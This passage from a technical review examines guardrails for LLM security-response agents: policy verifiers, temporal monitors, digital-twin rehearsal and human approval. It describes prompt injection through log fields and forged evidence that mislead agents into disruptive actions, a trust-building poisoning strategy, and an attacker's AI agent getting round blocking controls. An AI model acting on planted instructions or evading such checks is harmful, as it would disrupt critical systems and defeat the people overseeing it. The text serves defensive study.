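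The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" sends the command to the tool, "escalate" pages a person, and "block" returns an error to the agent.

### The Tier-0 guarantee

Agent-Lock blocks any disruptive action whose target is a Tier-0 asset. Disruptive actions include isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking an account and changing access rules. Addington states a guarantee that no executed action can disrupt a Tier-0 asset, and proves it under three assumptions:

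- The asset record labels every Tier-0 asset correctly. Agent-Lock treats a machine that is missing from the record as Tier 0.
- The security tools do what the verifier expects of an action and have no other side effects.
- An attacker can manipulate at most one log entry per decision, and can't alter the verifier or the asset record.

Every action has to pass the verifier. The Tier-0 rule uses only the type of action and the asset record, and the attacker can change neither the rule nor the record. A forged log can mislead the agent into proposing to isolate the domain controller, but the verifier will reject the action. Forging more log entries wouldn't change this, since the rule doesn't use the logs, but the protection does depend on keeping the asset record secure.

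The proof shows only that no disruptive action aimed at a Tier-0 asset will run. An action aimed at something else can still disrupt one. For example, an agent could block the domain controller's address at a firewall or disconnect a switch that the controller depends on. The second assumption merely excludes such side effects from the proof. The reachability rule is meant to catch them, so the protection depends on an accurate map of the network as well as correct Tier-0 labels.

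### Agent-Lock's test results

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic cases, running each one five times. The cases were built from recorded attacks on internet-connected devices and rewritten to look like a SOC's alerts. The agent used GPT-4, a model from 2023.

| Result | No verifier | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out (20 real attacks) | 98% | 96% | 94% |
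| Harmful or incorrect action carried out (15 harmless cases) | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful or incorrect action carried out (15 cases with planted instructions or forged evidence) | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock refused 6% of the valid actions. Checking only the format prevented few of the harmful actions, because a harmful request can be well formed. The verifier added an average of 54 milliseconds, while the model took two to five seconds to respond.

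The result is encouraging, but zero violations in only 30 cases is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10%. Addington wrote the rules and the cases, so the test shows little about situations that Addington did not foresee. Some newer models follow planted instructions much less often than GPT-4, so the problem may be smaller now than the test suggests, though the Tier-0 rule would work the same way with any model.

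A further experiment removed the check on source trust and repeated the ten cases with planted instructions. The instructions succeeded in eight of them. The check had stopped all ten because the instructions came from a browser-name field with a low trust score. This supports making the source of the evidence part of the decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results. With only a format check, the agent took harmful actions in 18% of the cases with planted or forged evidence, yet it did far worse in this experiment, when most of Agent-Lock was still in place. Addington does not explain the difference.

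In Addington's example code, the trust rule reads the source from the agent's request, and only for the first item of evidence. Since the agent may misreport the source, the verifier should use the reference to fetch the record and determine its source itself.

The trust scores also change over time. If *t* is a source's score and *r* the learning rate, the new score is (1 − *r*) × *t* after a bad outcome and (1 − *r*) × *t* + *r* after a good one. With an invented learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8, a source with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.81 after one bad outcome and loses its trusted status after a second. A source that starts at 0.5 passes the threshold after nine good outcomes, so a patient attacker might build trust with accurate but harmless records before planting a false one. The Tier-0 rule would still apply, because it ignores trust scores.

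Addington tested only Agent-Lock's checks on individual actions, not the parts that address side effects: the budgets, the reachability rule and the limit on bursts of actions. Addington lists long sequences of actions as future work.

### Rules about order and time

Some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a policy might require an agent to collect evidence before restoring a machine, or to have a recent approval. To enforce such a rule, the verifier has to keep a history. It can use only results that already exist, so a rule can't allow an isolation on the condition that the isolation turns out well. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) builds this restriction into its rule language.

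*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system that connects several monitors to one agent. A monitor is a program that follows events and reports whether they satisfy a rule. In the paper's incident-response example, the agent can carry out a destructive repair only if it obtained an approval within the last six steps and saved a copy of the system's state (a checkpoint) within the last three. Ferrando chose these limits for illustration.

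A limit counted in steps does not measure how much time has passed since an approval. If the agent does nothing overnight, no steps pass, and yesterday's approval still counts as fresh in the morning. An old approval also looks more recent than it is if the monitor does not receive the agent's diagnostic steps. If approvals should expire after an hour, the rule needs timestamps.

Ferrando also distinguishes attempted actions from completed ones. Suppose an agent requests a restoration without approval and the verifier blocks it. A monitor that checks whether the agent has ever made an unapproved request will report a violation from then on. If the verifier blocks every request while a violation is reported, it will block the restoration even after a manager approves it. A usable rule checks the current request against approvals and completed actions, and the failed attempt stays in the log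 for later review.

An approval also has to belong to the right incident. Ferrando tested eight requests to send a report outside the organisation, six of them unsafe. When the monitor had access to the approvals and the incident numbers, the system blocked the six unsafe requests and allowed the two safe ones. Without the incident numbers, it accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report about another. Without access to the approvals, it blocked both safe requests.

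The same problem affects SOCpilot's order rule. Its plans do not name machines, so a plan could collect evidence from the laptop, restore a server and still satisfy the rule. A stricter rule would require evidence from the machine being restored. Palumbo and colleagues built a similar rule for a programming agent, which could publish its code only after security scans had covered every recent edit.

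Blocking a forbidden action also requires the verifier to handle requests one at a time. Suppose two agents share a budget with one isolation left. If both check it before either acts, both will see one remaining and each will isolate a machine. The verifier has to check the budget and reserve the isolation in a single step. Ferrando's proof assumes this kind of ordering, and the experiments did not test agents acting at the same time.

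Most of Ferrando's evidence comes from scripted sequences of actions. Six of the 34 decisions in one set were unsafe. Used alone, a timing monitor and a report-content monitor each missed two of the six, but together they blocked all six without blocking a safe action. A language model chose the actions in only four runs of the incident-response example, and it was a small one, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. One run completed normally. In the other three, the system blocked an action because of a missing approval, an old approval and a report containing a secret, respectively. These four runs show that the parts work together, but they can't be used to estimate how often a response agent would break such rules in a real SOC.

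### When the inventory is out of date

A verifier that applies its rules correctly can still make the wrong decision if its records are wrong. Agent-Lock copies the asset record from the inventory every hour and may then cache a machine's tier for another 60 minutes, so a correction could take almost two hours to reach the verifier. Addington names outdated records as a subject for future tests.

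An inventory can stay wrong for much longer than that delay if nobody updates it. If an administrator turns a test server into a second domain controller but leaves its entry at Tier 3, the verifier would let an agent isolate the server. Treating unknown machines as Tier 0 would not help, because the server is in the inventory under the wrong tier.

Agent-Lock's default for unknown machines can also protect an attacker who works from a device that the organisation has never recorded. The rule treats that device as Tier 0, which has the strongest protection on the network, so the agent can't isolate it. Asking a person whether to isolate an unknown machine would be safer than blocking the action outright. Microsoft instead lets its automatic system contain the network addresses of devices that it has not identified.

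The target in Addington's example request is a network address, but many organisations reassign addresses as laptops connect and disconnect. The address in a morning alert may belong to another machine by the afternoon. The request should use an identifier that stays with the machine, such as the one its EDR software assigns.

A verifier can also compare the inventory with what a machine is doing. A server that answers login requests for the whole company is probably a domain controller, even if the inventory lists it as something else. Microsoft classifies devices by role and importance and uses the classification to choose the form of containment. If a machine's observed role doesn't match the inventory, the verifier can apply the higher of the two tiers and ask someone to correct the record.

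### Missing and mistaken rules

A verifier can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policies. *ActPlane* (2026) tested policies that a language model had generated from descriptions of office and personal-assistant tasks. The policies stopped 78 of the 106 tasks in which an agent would otherwise have done something unsafe. In the other 28, the agent completed the unsafe action without triggering any policy.

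The effect of a missing rule depends on the verifier's default. If the verifier allows everything that no rule forbids, a gap lets harmful actions through. SOCpilot has no rule about blocking an outgoing address, and the models proposed 90 such blocks that did not appear in the analysts' records. The verifier left all of them in the plans. If the verifier refuses everything that no rule permits, a gap stops useful actions, which can be just as serious during an attack. Referring actions that no rule covers to a person avoids both errors, but it takes time and analysts' attention.

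Comparing the rules with past incidents can reveal gaps, but only those that came up in these incidents. When Barbieri and colleagues compared their rules with the 200 incidents, they found that no rule required approval for isolating a machine, and added one. That rule later accounted for 35 of the 466 removals.

Rules can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each of their verifier's refusals with the correct solution to the task. The rule on cancellations was right in all 161 of its refusals, but a rule on baggage was right in only 2 of 42. The overall improvement in success rates had hidden the bad rule. A SOC should therefore check a sample of each rule's refusals. Otherwise, good results from other rules could hide one that blocks justified isolations.

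Language models are unreliable at translating a SOC's written policy into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the written policy has at least one formal rule, and that every formal rule has a basis in the written policy. Neither check can reveal omissions in the written policy itself.

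Addington suggests managing rules like other important software. A colleague reviews each change, and the team tests the new rules on records of past incidents before using them. This would show, for example, whether a new rule would have blocked last month's correct isolation of a file server. Urgent rules expire automatically, and each log entry includes the version of the rules that produced the decision.

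### When the domain controller is compromised

Agent-Lock's Tier-0 rule prevents an agent from mistakenly isolating a healthy domain controller, but also from isolating one that an attacker controls. Suppose the probability of compromise, given the evidence, is 90%. Using the earlier figures, isolation would lose the company 2,000 working days but prevent an expected loss of 9,000 (90% of 10,000). If the verifier blocked isolation, the company would therefore lose 7,000 more working days on average.

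Agent-Lock's verdict makes this worse because it blocks the request without escalating it, so the agent receives an error and nobody is paged. Agent-Lock logs the decision, but an analyst might not read it until the attacker has encrypted the network. Changing the verdict to "escalate" would still protect against mistaken isolations and would also alert a person that the agent has flagged the domain controller as suspicious.

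Microsoft described a ransomware attack on a manufacturer in which the attacker logged in to a domain controller with a stolen administrator account, tried to disable the antivirus software, and created new administrator accounts. When the attacker tried to start the ransomware, Microsoft's automatic system contained two of the accounts and the device the attacker was using. The attacker returned with another of the new accounts and began encrypting other machines from the domain controller. The system then contained that account and restricted the domain controller, which stopped the encryption on the machines that Microsoft's software protected.

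A verifier could use this partial containment as a fourth verdict. When an agent requests isolation of a Tier-0 asset, the verifier would substitute the partial measure and page a person to decide whether to isolate the asset fully. SOCpilot already changes plans instead of only accepting or rejecting them, but its catalogue has no partial containment action.

Microsoft's incident response team advises organisations under a ransomware attack to disconnect or shut down at least one domain controller they know to be clean in each domain, so that it survives the attack. A flat ban on isolating Tier-0 assets would block this step, so the rules need an exception that an authorised person can invoke.

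An attacker who takes over a security administrator's account could use the exception to shut down every domain controller. A preview feature from Microsoft prioritises preventing such misuse. When an organisation installs Microsoft's EDR software on a Tier-0 machine, it selects which remote response actions the software will accept, and nobody can change the selection after deployment. This stops an intruder from loosening the restrictions, but it also stops defenders from adding an action they discover they need during an attack.

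## Rehearsing a response in a simulation or a copy of the network

A SOC can rehearse a response before carrying it out to look for problems that a policy verifier can't detect. The verifier can establish that an agent is allowed to restart a company's web server, but not whether the command will work or whether the restart will break something else. The command may name a service that the machine doesn't have, or the payroll program may have an undocumented dependency on the server. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update, for example, passed an automatic check but would probably have crashed a test machine.

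Rehearsals differ in how much of the real network they reproduce. A program can use the network's configuration to predict which machines can still reach each other after an action. A language model can predict the consequences of an action from what it learned in training. A digital twin, a working copy of the network, can run the actual commands.

More realism usually takes more time and computing power. Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026), in *Aether*, compare four ways of testing a network change.

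| Method | Realism | Network size it can handle | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | Low to medium | Large | Covers routing and access rules, but not traffic |
| Simulation | Medium | Medium | Needs a map of the network from another tool |
| Emulation (real software on virtual machines) | High | Small | Needs a lot of computing power |
| Physical copy | Highest | Smallest | Can test only a limited part of the network |

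Most digital twins for incident response use emulation. The comparison leaves out simulation by a language model, whose realism depends on how much information the model has about the systems involved.

### Predicting which connections will change

A router's configuration determines where it sends each kind of traffic, so a program can calculate the paths through a network without sending any data. Most such programs check one version of the network against fixed requirements, for example that all traffic to a secure zone passes through a firewall. To find a change's side effects this way, an engineer would have to list everything that should stay the same. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the paths before and after a change. The engineer describes only the intended difference, and the paper's tool, Rela, reports any other path that changed.

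In one example, engineers at a large cloud provider wanted to stop some traffic from passing through a particular region. This took four attempts over three weeks. The first attempt had no effect, because routers in that region had a setting that overrode the shorter path. The second moved the traffic, but a typo also diverted unrelated traffic. The third fixed the typo, but an old configuration error sent the traffic back through part of the region. This had also happened on the second attempt, but the engineers had overlooked it among all the other changes. A rule about which routers they could reconfigure would have allowed all four attempts.

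Xu and colleagues tested Rela on seven months of complex, high-risk changes to a network of more than 1,000 routers. It checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes. The largest changes affected more than 10,000 groups of traffic, and an experienced engineer can inspect only tens of groups a day by hand.

A SOC could use the same method for containment. The description for isolating a laptop would be that it loses every connection except the one to the EDR service, and that nothing else changes. If the agent chose a command that would disconnect the whole office, the tool would list the extra lost paths. If the agent chose to isolate a domain controller, the tool would list the lost paths but could not show that people would be unable to log in. Rela also doesn't cover firewalls that keep track of open connections.

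Engineers at Cisco and Swisscom developed Aether, which adds language-model agents to this kind of check. The agents read an engineer's description of a planned change, write tests for it and run them on a model of the network that the system regularly updates with live data. Auge and colleagues report that Aether detected every error in a set of invented changes and past incidents at a large internet provider, and that each check took six to seven minutes. A person still approves the change. The evaluation covered planned changes with no attacker involved, but a check of that length could fit into many responses.

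### Asking a language model what would happen

A network model can show that a machine will lose its connections, but not whether this will help end the attack. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) uses a language model to predict whether it will. The paper divides recovery into six stages: containing the attack, assessing its reach and severity, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening against a repeat, and restoring services.

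At each step, the model proposes three actions and simulates three recoveries for each. In each simulation, it predicts which stages the action would complete, chooses the next action, and repeats this until it predicts that all six stages are complete. The system then selects the action with the shortest average simulated recovery. This is called lookahead planning. An action that achieves nothing, such as patching a flaw that doesn't exist, should lead to longer simulated recoveries because all the work remains.

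The researchers trained a small model on 68,000 example incidents and tested it on logs from 25 other incidents, comparing its actions with reference answers. Its plans averaged 13.5 actions, with unnecessary steps counted double, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three larger models. Without lookahead planning, the small model's average rose to 20.9. The two models failed to complete the recovery about equally often, in 3.0% of the small model's plans and 3.3% of Gemini's, so the main benefit was shorter plans.

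### The guarantee and its assumptions

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. Their proof treats every other action as helpful, so it doesn't cover actions that make matters worse, such as isolating a healthy domain controller.

The proof has two parts. If at least one of the proposed actions is useful, the planner will choose a useful one, provided that it simulates enough recoveries and that:

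δ > 2 × η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time from any useful action, and η is the total error in the model's probabilities for the possible next states. J is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and J′ is the model's estimate of J.

This condition is very strict. Suppose J and J′ are both 13 actions and a useful action saves at least one. Then η must be below 1/364, so the model can assign only about 0.14% of the probability to the wrong states. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) trained a similar model in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, and 98% of its predicted states matched the reference answers exactly. The 2% error rate doesn't measure η, but it suggests that such models are well short of the required accuracy.

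The second part of the proof covers the case in which every proposed action is useless. If each of N actions is useless with probability h, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are is h to the power N. With h at 10% and three actions, that is 0.1%. But h has to be estimated from a sample. If L is the number of sampled actions, the probability that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more is at most:

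e^(−2 × ε² × L)

Hammar and colleagues sampled 30 actions, which gives an ε of about 0.28 at 99% confidence. If the measured rate were 10%, the true rate could therefore be as high as 38%. The bound for three actions would then be about 5%, rather than the 0.1% calculated from the measured rate alone.

Independence is also doubtful, because the same model proposes all the actions from the same logs, and one misleading log entry could make all of them wrong. As the number of proposals increased in the experiment, the measured rate of useless choices stayed below the bound but fell much more slowly than the formula predicts. The researchers concluded that the conditions of the proof were not fully met, probably because they simulated only three recoveries per action. Errors shared across the proposals could also have slowed the decline. The researchers recommend that a person validate the actions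 before execution in most cases.

### Declining to choose an action

In a later version, the system can decline to choose any of the proposed actions. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, have it compare the predicted recovery times of three proposals. If the times differ too much, the system asks for feedback from a digital twin or an expert and then proposes new actions. The measure of agreement is:

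agreement = e^(−0.9 × variance of the predicted times)

The system proceeds only if the agreement is above 0.9. Predictions of 6, 6 and 7 actions have a variance of 0.22 and an agreement of 0.82, so even this small difference would trigger a request for feedback.

The researchers chose the threshold using 100 cases in which the model's preferred action was useless, so that at most 5% of such cases would pass. If 20% of the model's choices were useless, up to 1% of all its choices would be useless and still pass. The guarantee assumes that new incidents resemble the 100 cases, which may not hold for a new kind of attack. The measure compares only predicted times, not the actions themselves, so isolating the laptop and isolating the domain controller would count as full agreement if the model expected both to leave six more actions to take.

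In tests, the option to decline reduced the rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of the requests were unnecessary. If each request meant a slow run in a digital twin, the unnecessary ones would waste a lot of time.

The agent that Gao, Hammar and Li describe also predicts the security alerts that should follow each action, then compares them with the actual alerts. If they differ greatly, GPT-5.2 revises the suspected attack method and the agent plans again. This can correct a mistaken diagnosis, but only after the agent has acted on the real system. The predictions were least accurate for normal activity, scoring 0.57 out of 1, against 0.74 to 0.88 for four common attack patterns. An agent responding to a false alarm would therefore get the least reliable warning that its diagnosis was wrong.

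Gao and colleagues report recoveries up to 23% faster than those of larger models, but they counted each action as one unit of time, with a penalty for unnecessary steps, and used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the actions were effective. Producing a five-action plan took about 20 minutes.

### Building a digital twin

A language model can simulate a successful recovery with a command that would fail on the real machine. Running the command in a digital twin, a working copy of the network, would expose the error. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes an open-source platform that builds these twins from a configuration file. Each machine becomes a container, a lightweight package that runs the same software as the original. The platform also imitates network delays, runs scripted attacks and simulates users of the services.

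An attack or a configuration change can take several minutes in the twin but only milliseconds in a simulation. CSLE therefore uses simulation to search for a good strategy and the twin to test it.

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) combined the two methods on a network of five servers. A simulation of how the attack might spread determined which server to recover first, and the twin tested the commands. About 90% of recoveries succeeded, compared with less than 75% for the larger models. Two earlier language-model methods succeeded in 50% to 65% of cases. One of these, the 2025 lookahead planner, relied on the model's own predictions, so running the commands in the twin probably caught errors that those predictions missed.

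### Replaying the attack to test the diagnosis

A recovery plan can work in a digital twin and still be wrong if the diagnosis is wrong. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) therefore uses the twin to test the diagnosis as well. The framework runs on a copy of a company network, adapted from CSLE, with about 33 components.

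A language model reads the alerts and logs and reconstructs the steps of the attack and their targets. The framework then carries out that attack in the twin and compares the results with the real incident, including the affected machines, the attacker's privileges, the alerts and any signs of a backdoor. If they differ, the model gets a list of the differences and revises its diagnosis. The researchers allowed one revision.

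They tested three attacks, named after the attacker's supposed skill. Averaging their results for each attack step shows that the model identified 50% of the steps in the "novice" attack before the replay and 60% afterwards. The share rose from 76% to 87% for the "experienced" attack and was 100% both times for the "expert" attack. The largest improvement was for a flaw that gives an attacker administrator rights, which the model found in 15% of its attempts before the replay and 65% afterwards.

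The replay helps, but it can't confirm that a diagnosis is complete, because two different attacks may leave the same traces. The replay's traces can also differ from the real ones because the twin is out of date, but the framework always treats differences as errors in the diagnosis. And if a SOC infects its twin by replaying the inferred attack, the twin won't contain any backdoor that the diagnosis missed, so the rehearsal can't reveal that the plan fails to remove it.

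### Choosing an action by running it

The framework next decides which machine to recover first. The others have to wait while it works on one machine, so it multiplies that machine's estimated recovery time by the number of machines waiting. If four machines are compromised and the first takes 10 minutes, the delay is 30 machine-minutes. The framework weights all machines equally, even a domain controller and a laptop, whereas the five-server version weighted them by importance. The newer framework also assumes that the attack does not spread while machines wait.

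It then takes the selected machine through the same six recovery stages. At each step:

1. The planning agent, a language model, proposes two actions and continues each into two possible recoveries.
2. The execution agent, another language model, turns every action into commands, and adds commands that check the result.
3. A compatibility check confirms that the commands fit the files, services and network connections in the twin.
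4. The twin runs the commands, and the framework checks whether they had the intended effect.
5. The framework returns the twin to its saved state before testing the next recovery.

The cost of an action a is:

c(a) = the time its commands take in the twin, if it passes both checks

c(a) = ∞, if it fails either check

To compare the proposals, the framework adds up the costs of all the actions in each recovery and averages the totals:

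Q = (total for recovery 1 + total for recovery 2) / 2

It chooses the proposal with the lowest Q. If every proposal has an infinite cost, it takes no action and the planning attempt fails.

As an invented example, suppose the agent proposes two ways to contain an attack on a web server. Blocking the attacker's address leads to recoveries of 50 and 70 seconds, so Q is 60. Stopping the web service leads to one recovery of 40 seconds and another in which a later command tries to restart the service under the wrong name. The framework treats that recovery's time as infinite, which makes Q infinite for this option, so it blocks the address.

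If the restart had worked and the second recovery had also taken 40 seconds, the framework would have stopped the web service, because the formula counts the time the commands take, not the disruption to users. Similarly, the framework could choose to isolate a domain controller fully over a partial measure that takes a few seconds longer. A twin could help prevent this. CSLE's simulated users could try to log in during the rehearsal, and the planner could assign an infinite cost to any action that stops them. Gao and colleagues' cost formula doesn't include such a test.

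The infinite cost is also strict, because it rules out a good first action if any later action in either recovery fails. Suppose each recovery has six actions and each action has an independent 95% chance of passing. A proposal would then pass only 54% of the time, and the framework would reject both proposals 21% of the time.

### Results on the 33-component network

The comparison models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For each attack and measure, the table gives the best result among the three.

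| Attack | Recoveries that succeeded: framework / best other model | Mean planning time: framework / fastest other model | Mean execution time: framework / fastest other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% / 72% | 79.8 / 28.5 minutes | 43.5 / 66.7 seconds |
| Experienced | 88% / 67% | 102.9 / 71.4 minutes | 137.9 / 142.8 seconds |
| Expert | 86% / 60% | 106.7 / 77.2 minutes | 144.4 / 145.0 seconds |

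The framework's advantage is reliability rather than speed. In the novice attack, its execution took about 23 seconds less than GPT-5.5's, but its planning took 51 minutes longer.

A recovery counted as successful if it completed all six stages and its commands passed the checks in the twin. Nobody ran the plans on a live network. Scoring plans in the twin favours the framework, which had already used that twin to discard plans that failed. A command that works only because the twin differs from the real network would also count as a success. The results show that testing commands helps an agent find ones that work in the test environment, but not how many would work in a real company.

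### Which incidents can wait

Microsoft's automatic system isolated the infected device at QNET in 128 seconds, and Capita should have quarantined its device within an hour. An 80-minute rehearsal would have been too slow in both cases. But restoring systems after an attack often takes weeks, so a rehearsal that adds an hour or two may make little difference.

Let r be the probability that a rehearsal prevents a harmful action, and F the loss that the action would have caused. Let w be the probability that the attack does further damage during the wait, and L the size of that damage. A rehearsal is worthwhile when:

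r × F > w × L

Suppose r is 10%, and take the other figures from the earlier example of the laptop and the domain controller. Wrongly isolating the laptop loses 1 working day, while leaving an attacker on it loses 50, so a rehearsal is worthwhile only if w is below 0.2%. For the domain controller, the losses are 2,000 and 10,000 working days, so w has to be below 2%. If an intruder is active on either machine, the risk during an 80-minute wait is probably much higher than these limits.

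Containment can reduce w enough to make the wait acceptable. A SOC could first apply a limited, easily reversed measure, then rehearse eviction, hardening and restoration in the twin. Gao and colleagues did not test this approach, since their framework plans containment in the twin along with the other stages. A SOC could also rehearse common actions, such as isolating one of its two domain controllers, before any incident and use the results when an attack occurs.

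### How far a twin drifts from the real network

There is little evidence on how closely digital twins match live networks. Hammar found that strategies learned in simulation performed almost as well in the twin as in simulation, but did not test them in a production network for safety and operational reasons. The small gap in performance therefore shows only how well the simulation matched the twin.

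In one experiment, Hammar gave the simulation the wrong probability that an attack would succeed. The simulation's forecasts of performance became noticeably less accurate, but the strategies learned from it worked about as well in the twin. An inaccurate simulation may therefore lead to a good choice, at least when only one number is wrong.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Hammar proves that the error in a strategy's predicted total score is at most:

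α × γ × β / (1 − γ)²

Here α is the total error in the model's probabilities for the next state, β is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Hammar's experiments used a γ of 0.99. With an α of only 0.01, the error could be as large as 99β, while the highest possible total score is 100β. Hammar describes the bound as conservative, but it means even a close match between a model and a network guarantees very little.

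Twins may also leave out important systems. All 31 machines in Hammar's twin run Linux (Ubuntu or Debian), so a test on it would reveal little about isolating a Windows domain controller.

A SOC can regularly update a twin from live data, as Aether does with its model, or copy the affected machines when an incident begins, as Gao and colleagues suggest for cloud systems. The copy includes whatever the attacker changed, which is useful for testing eviction, but the SOC has to keep it isolated from the real network.

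The cost of maintaining a twin is also uncertain. Hammar ran twins of 31 and 64 machines on a server with 24 processor cores and 768 GB of memory, which a large company could easily afford. Neither Hammar nor Gao and colleagues measured how much staff time it takes to keep a twin accurate or how quickly it becomes outdated. A company that can't keep its asset inventory up to date will probably struggle to maintain a working copy of its network.

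Even an accurate twin can become outdated during a rehearsal of 80 to 107 minutes, because an administrator may restart a service or the attacker may move to another machine. The SOC should therefore repeat the policy and compatibility checks with current data before running the plan on the live network. If a file, service or connection has changed, the agent needs to revise the plan and test it again.

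## What human approval catches and what it misses

A proposed action can comply with policy and work in a rehearsal but still be a mistake, because the diagnosis is wrong or nobody recorded a relevant fact. An approval gate gives an authorised person a chance to notice the mistake. It also delays the response until that person is available, and they may accept whatever the agent proposes.

### The case for asking a person

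People know things that no system has recorded. If an agent proposes isolating a domain controller because a new administrator account logged in to it at 3 a.m., an analyst may know that a contractor is replacing the server that week. The analyst can also phone the server's owner, whose answer an intruder can't change by writing to the logs.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-month study of a university SOC in which two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. The team built an agent that investigated alerts but could only read data. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports, but the final decision still depended on their knowledge of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts. The analyst who closed an alert remained responsible for the decision, even if the agent had supplied wrong information.

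The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in critical security work. It credits analysts with accountability, judgement about context, and the ability to recognise threats unlike any in an AI system's training data. NIST similarly recommends that organisations let human responders choose and perform containment.

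### The case against relying on approval

The main objection to human approval is that it delays the response. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for letting AI detect and remediate threats at machine speed. Another objection is volume. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports the view that human approval is not always advisable when companies will soon run thousands of agents. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's SOC whose analysts could tolerate ten false alarms a day. When the company's systems grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within that limit fell by half.

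A person who has to approve many requests may stop reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that this "approval fatigue" is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. If people approve everything, the approval step delays the response without making it safer, and managers may wrongly believe the control still works.

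Some evidence from outside security suggests that human approval can become reflexive or be skipped altogether. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Justified trust could explain part of the change, but reflexive approval better explains the drop in comments, according to the paper. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval.

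### Attack times and approval times

CrowdStrike measures how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another, which it calls breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Unit 42, the incident response team at Palo Alto Networks, measured the time to data theft. In the fastest 25% of its cases, that time fell from 285 minutes to 72 minutes in a year, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

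AI agents can shorten these times further. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation that CrowdStrike investigated. When security controls blocked the attacker's AI agent, it switched tactics within 29 seconds and targeted the domain controller. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server. CrowdStrike has since begun to abandon breakout time as a metric, and its president said there was no gap left to measure.

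Reading an approval request can take less than a minute, and analysts in Microsoft's trial, described below, spent about three minutes on each malicious email. Either would fit within a 29-minute breakout. A 27-second breakout would be too fast for both, and even for Microsoft's automatic isolation at QNET, which took 128 seconds.

Finding someone to decide can take much longer. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. This is an extreme case because the institute relies on volunteers, who had to assemble in person. But Capita, a large company, took 58 hours to quarantine a device.

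Waiting ten minutes for approval matters less against an intruder who collects documents over several weeks than against one preparing to deploy ransomware. Many attacks are of the slower kind. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports that the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025, largely because of long espionage operations. Rapid7 found that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks.

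### Microsoft's randomised trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how analysts respond when an AI agent is wrong. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The 167 participants, all professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, each judged whether 25 emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious.

Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

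- The Control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and had no AI help.
- The Aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, along with its verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without any mention of AI.

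The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to introduce errors. Each analyst's 25 emails included one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict. For the malicious email, Bono used an explanation taken from a similar harmless one. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as identifying a harmless one.

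The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. The Control group never saw the agent's verdict, so its figures show how people judged the same kinds of email without the agent's help.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
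| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Analysts missed 46% of attacks when the agent wrongly labeled them "not malicious", compared with 17% when they worked without the agent. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the machine did not flag, from errors of commission, in which they follow its incorrect advice. In security work, an error of omission can leave an attacker in place, and an error of commission can isolate a healthy computer.

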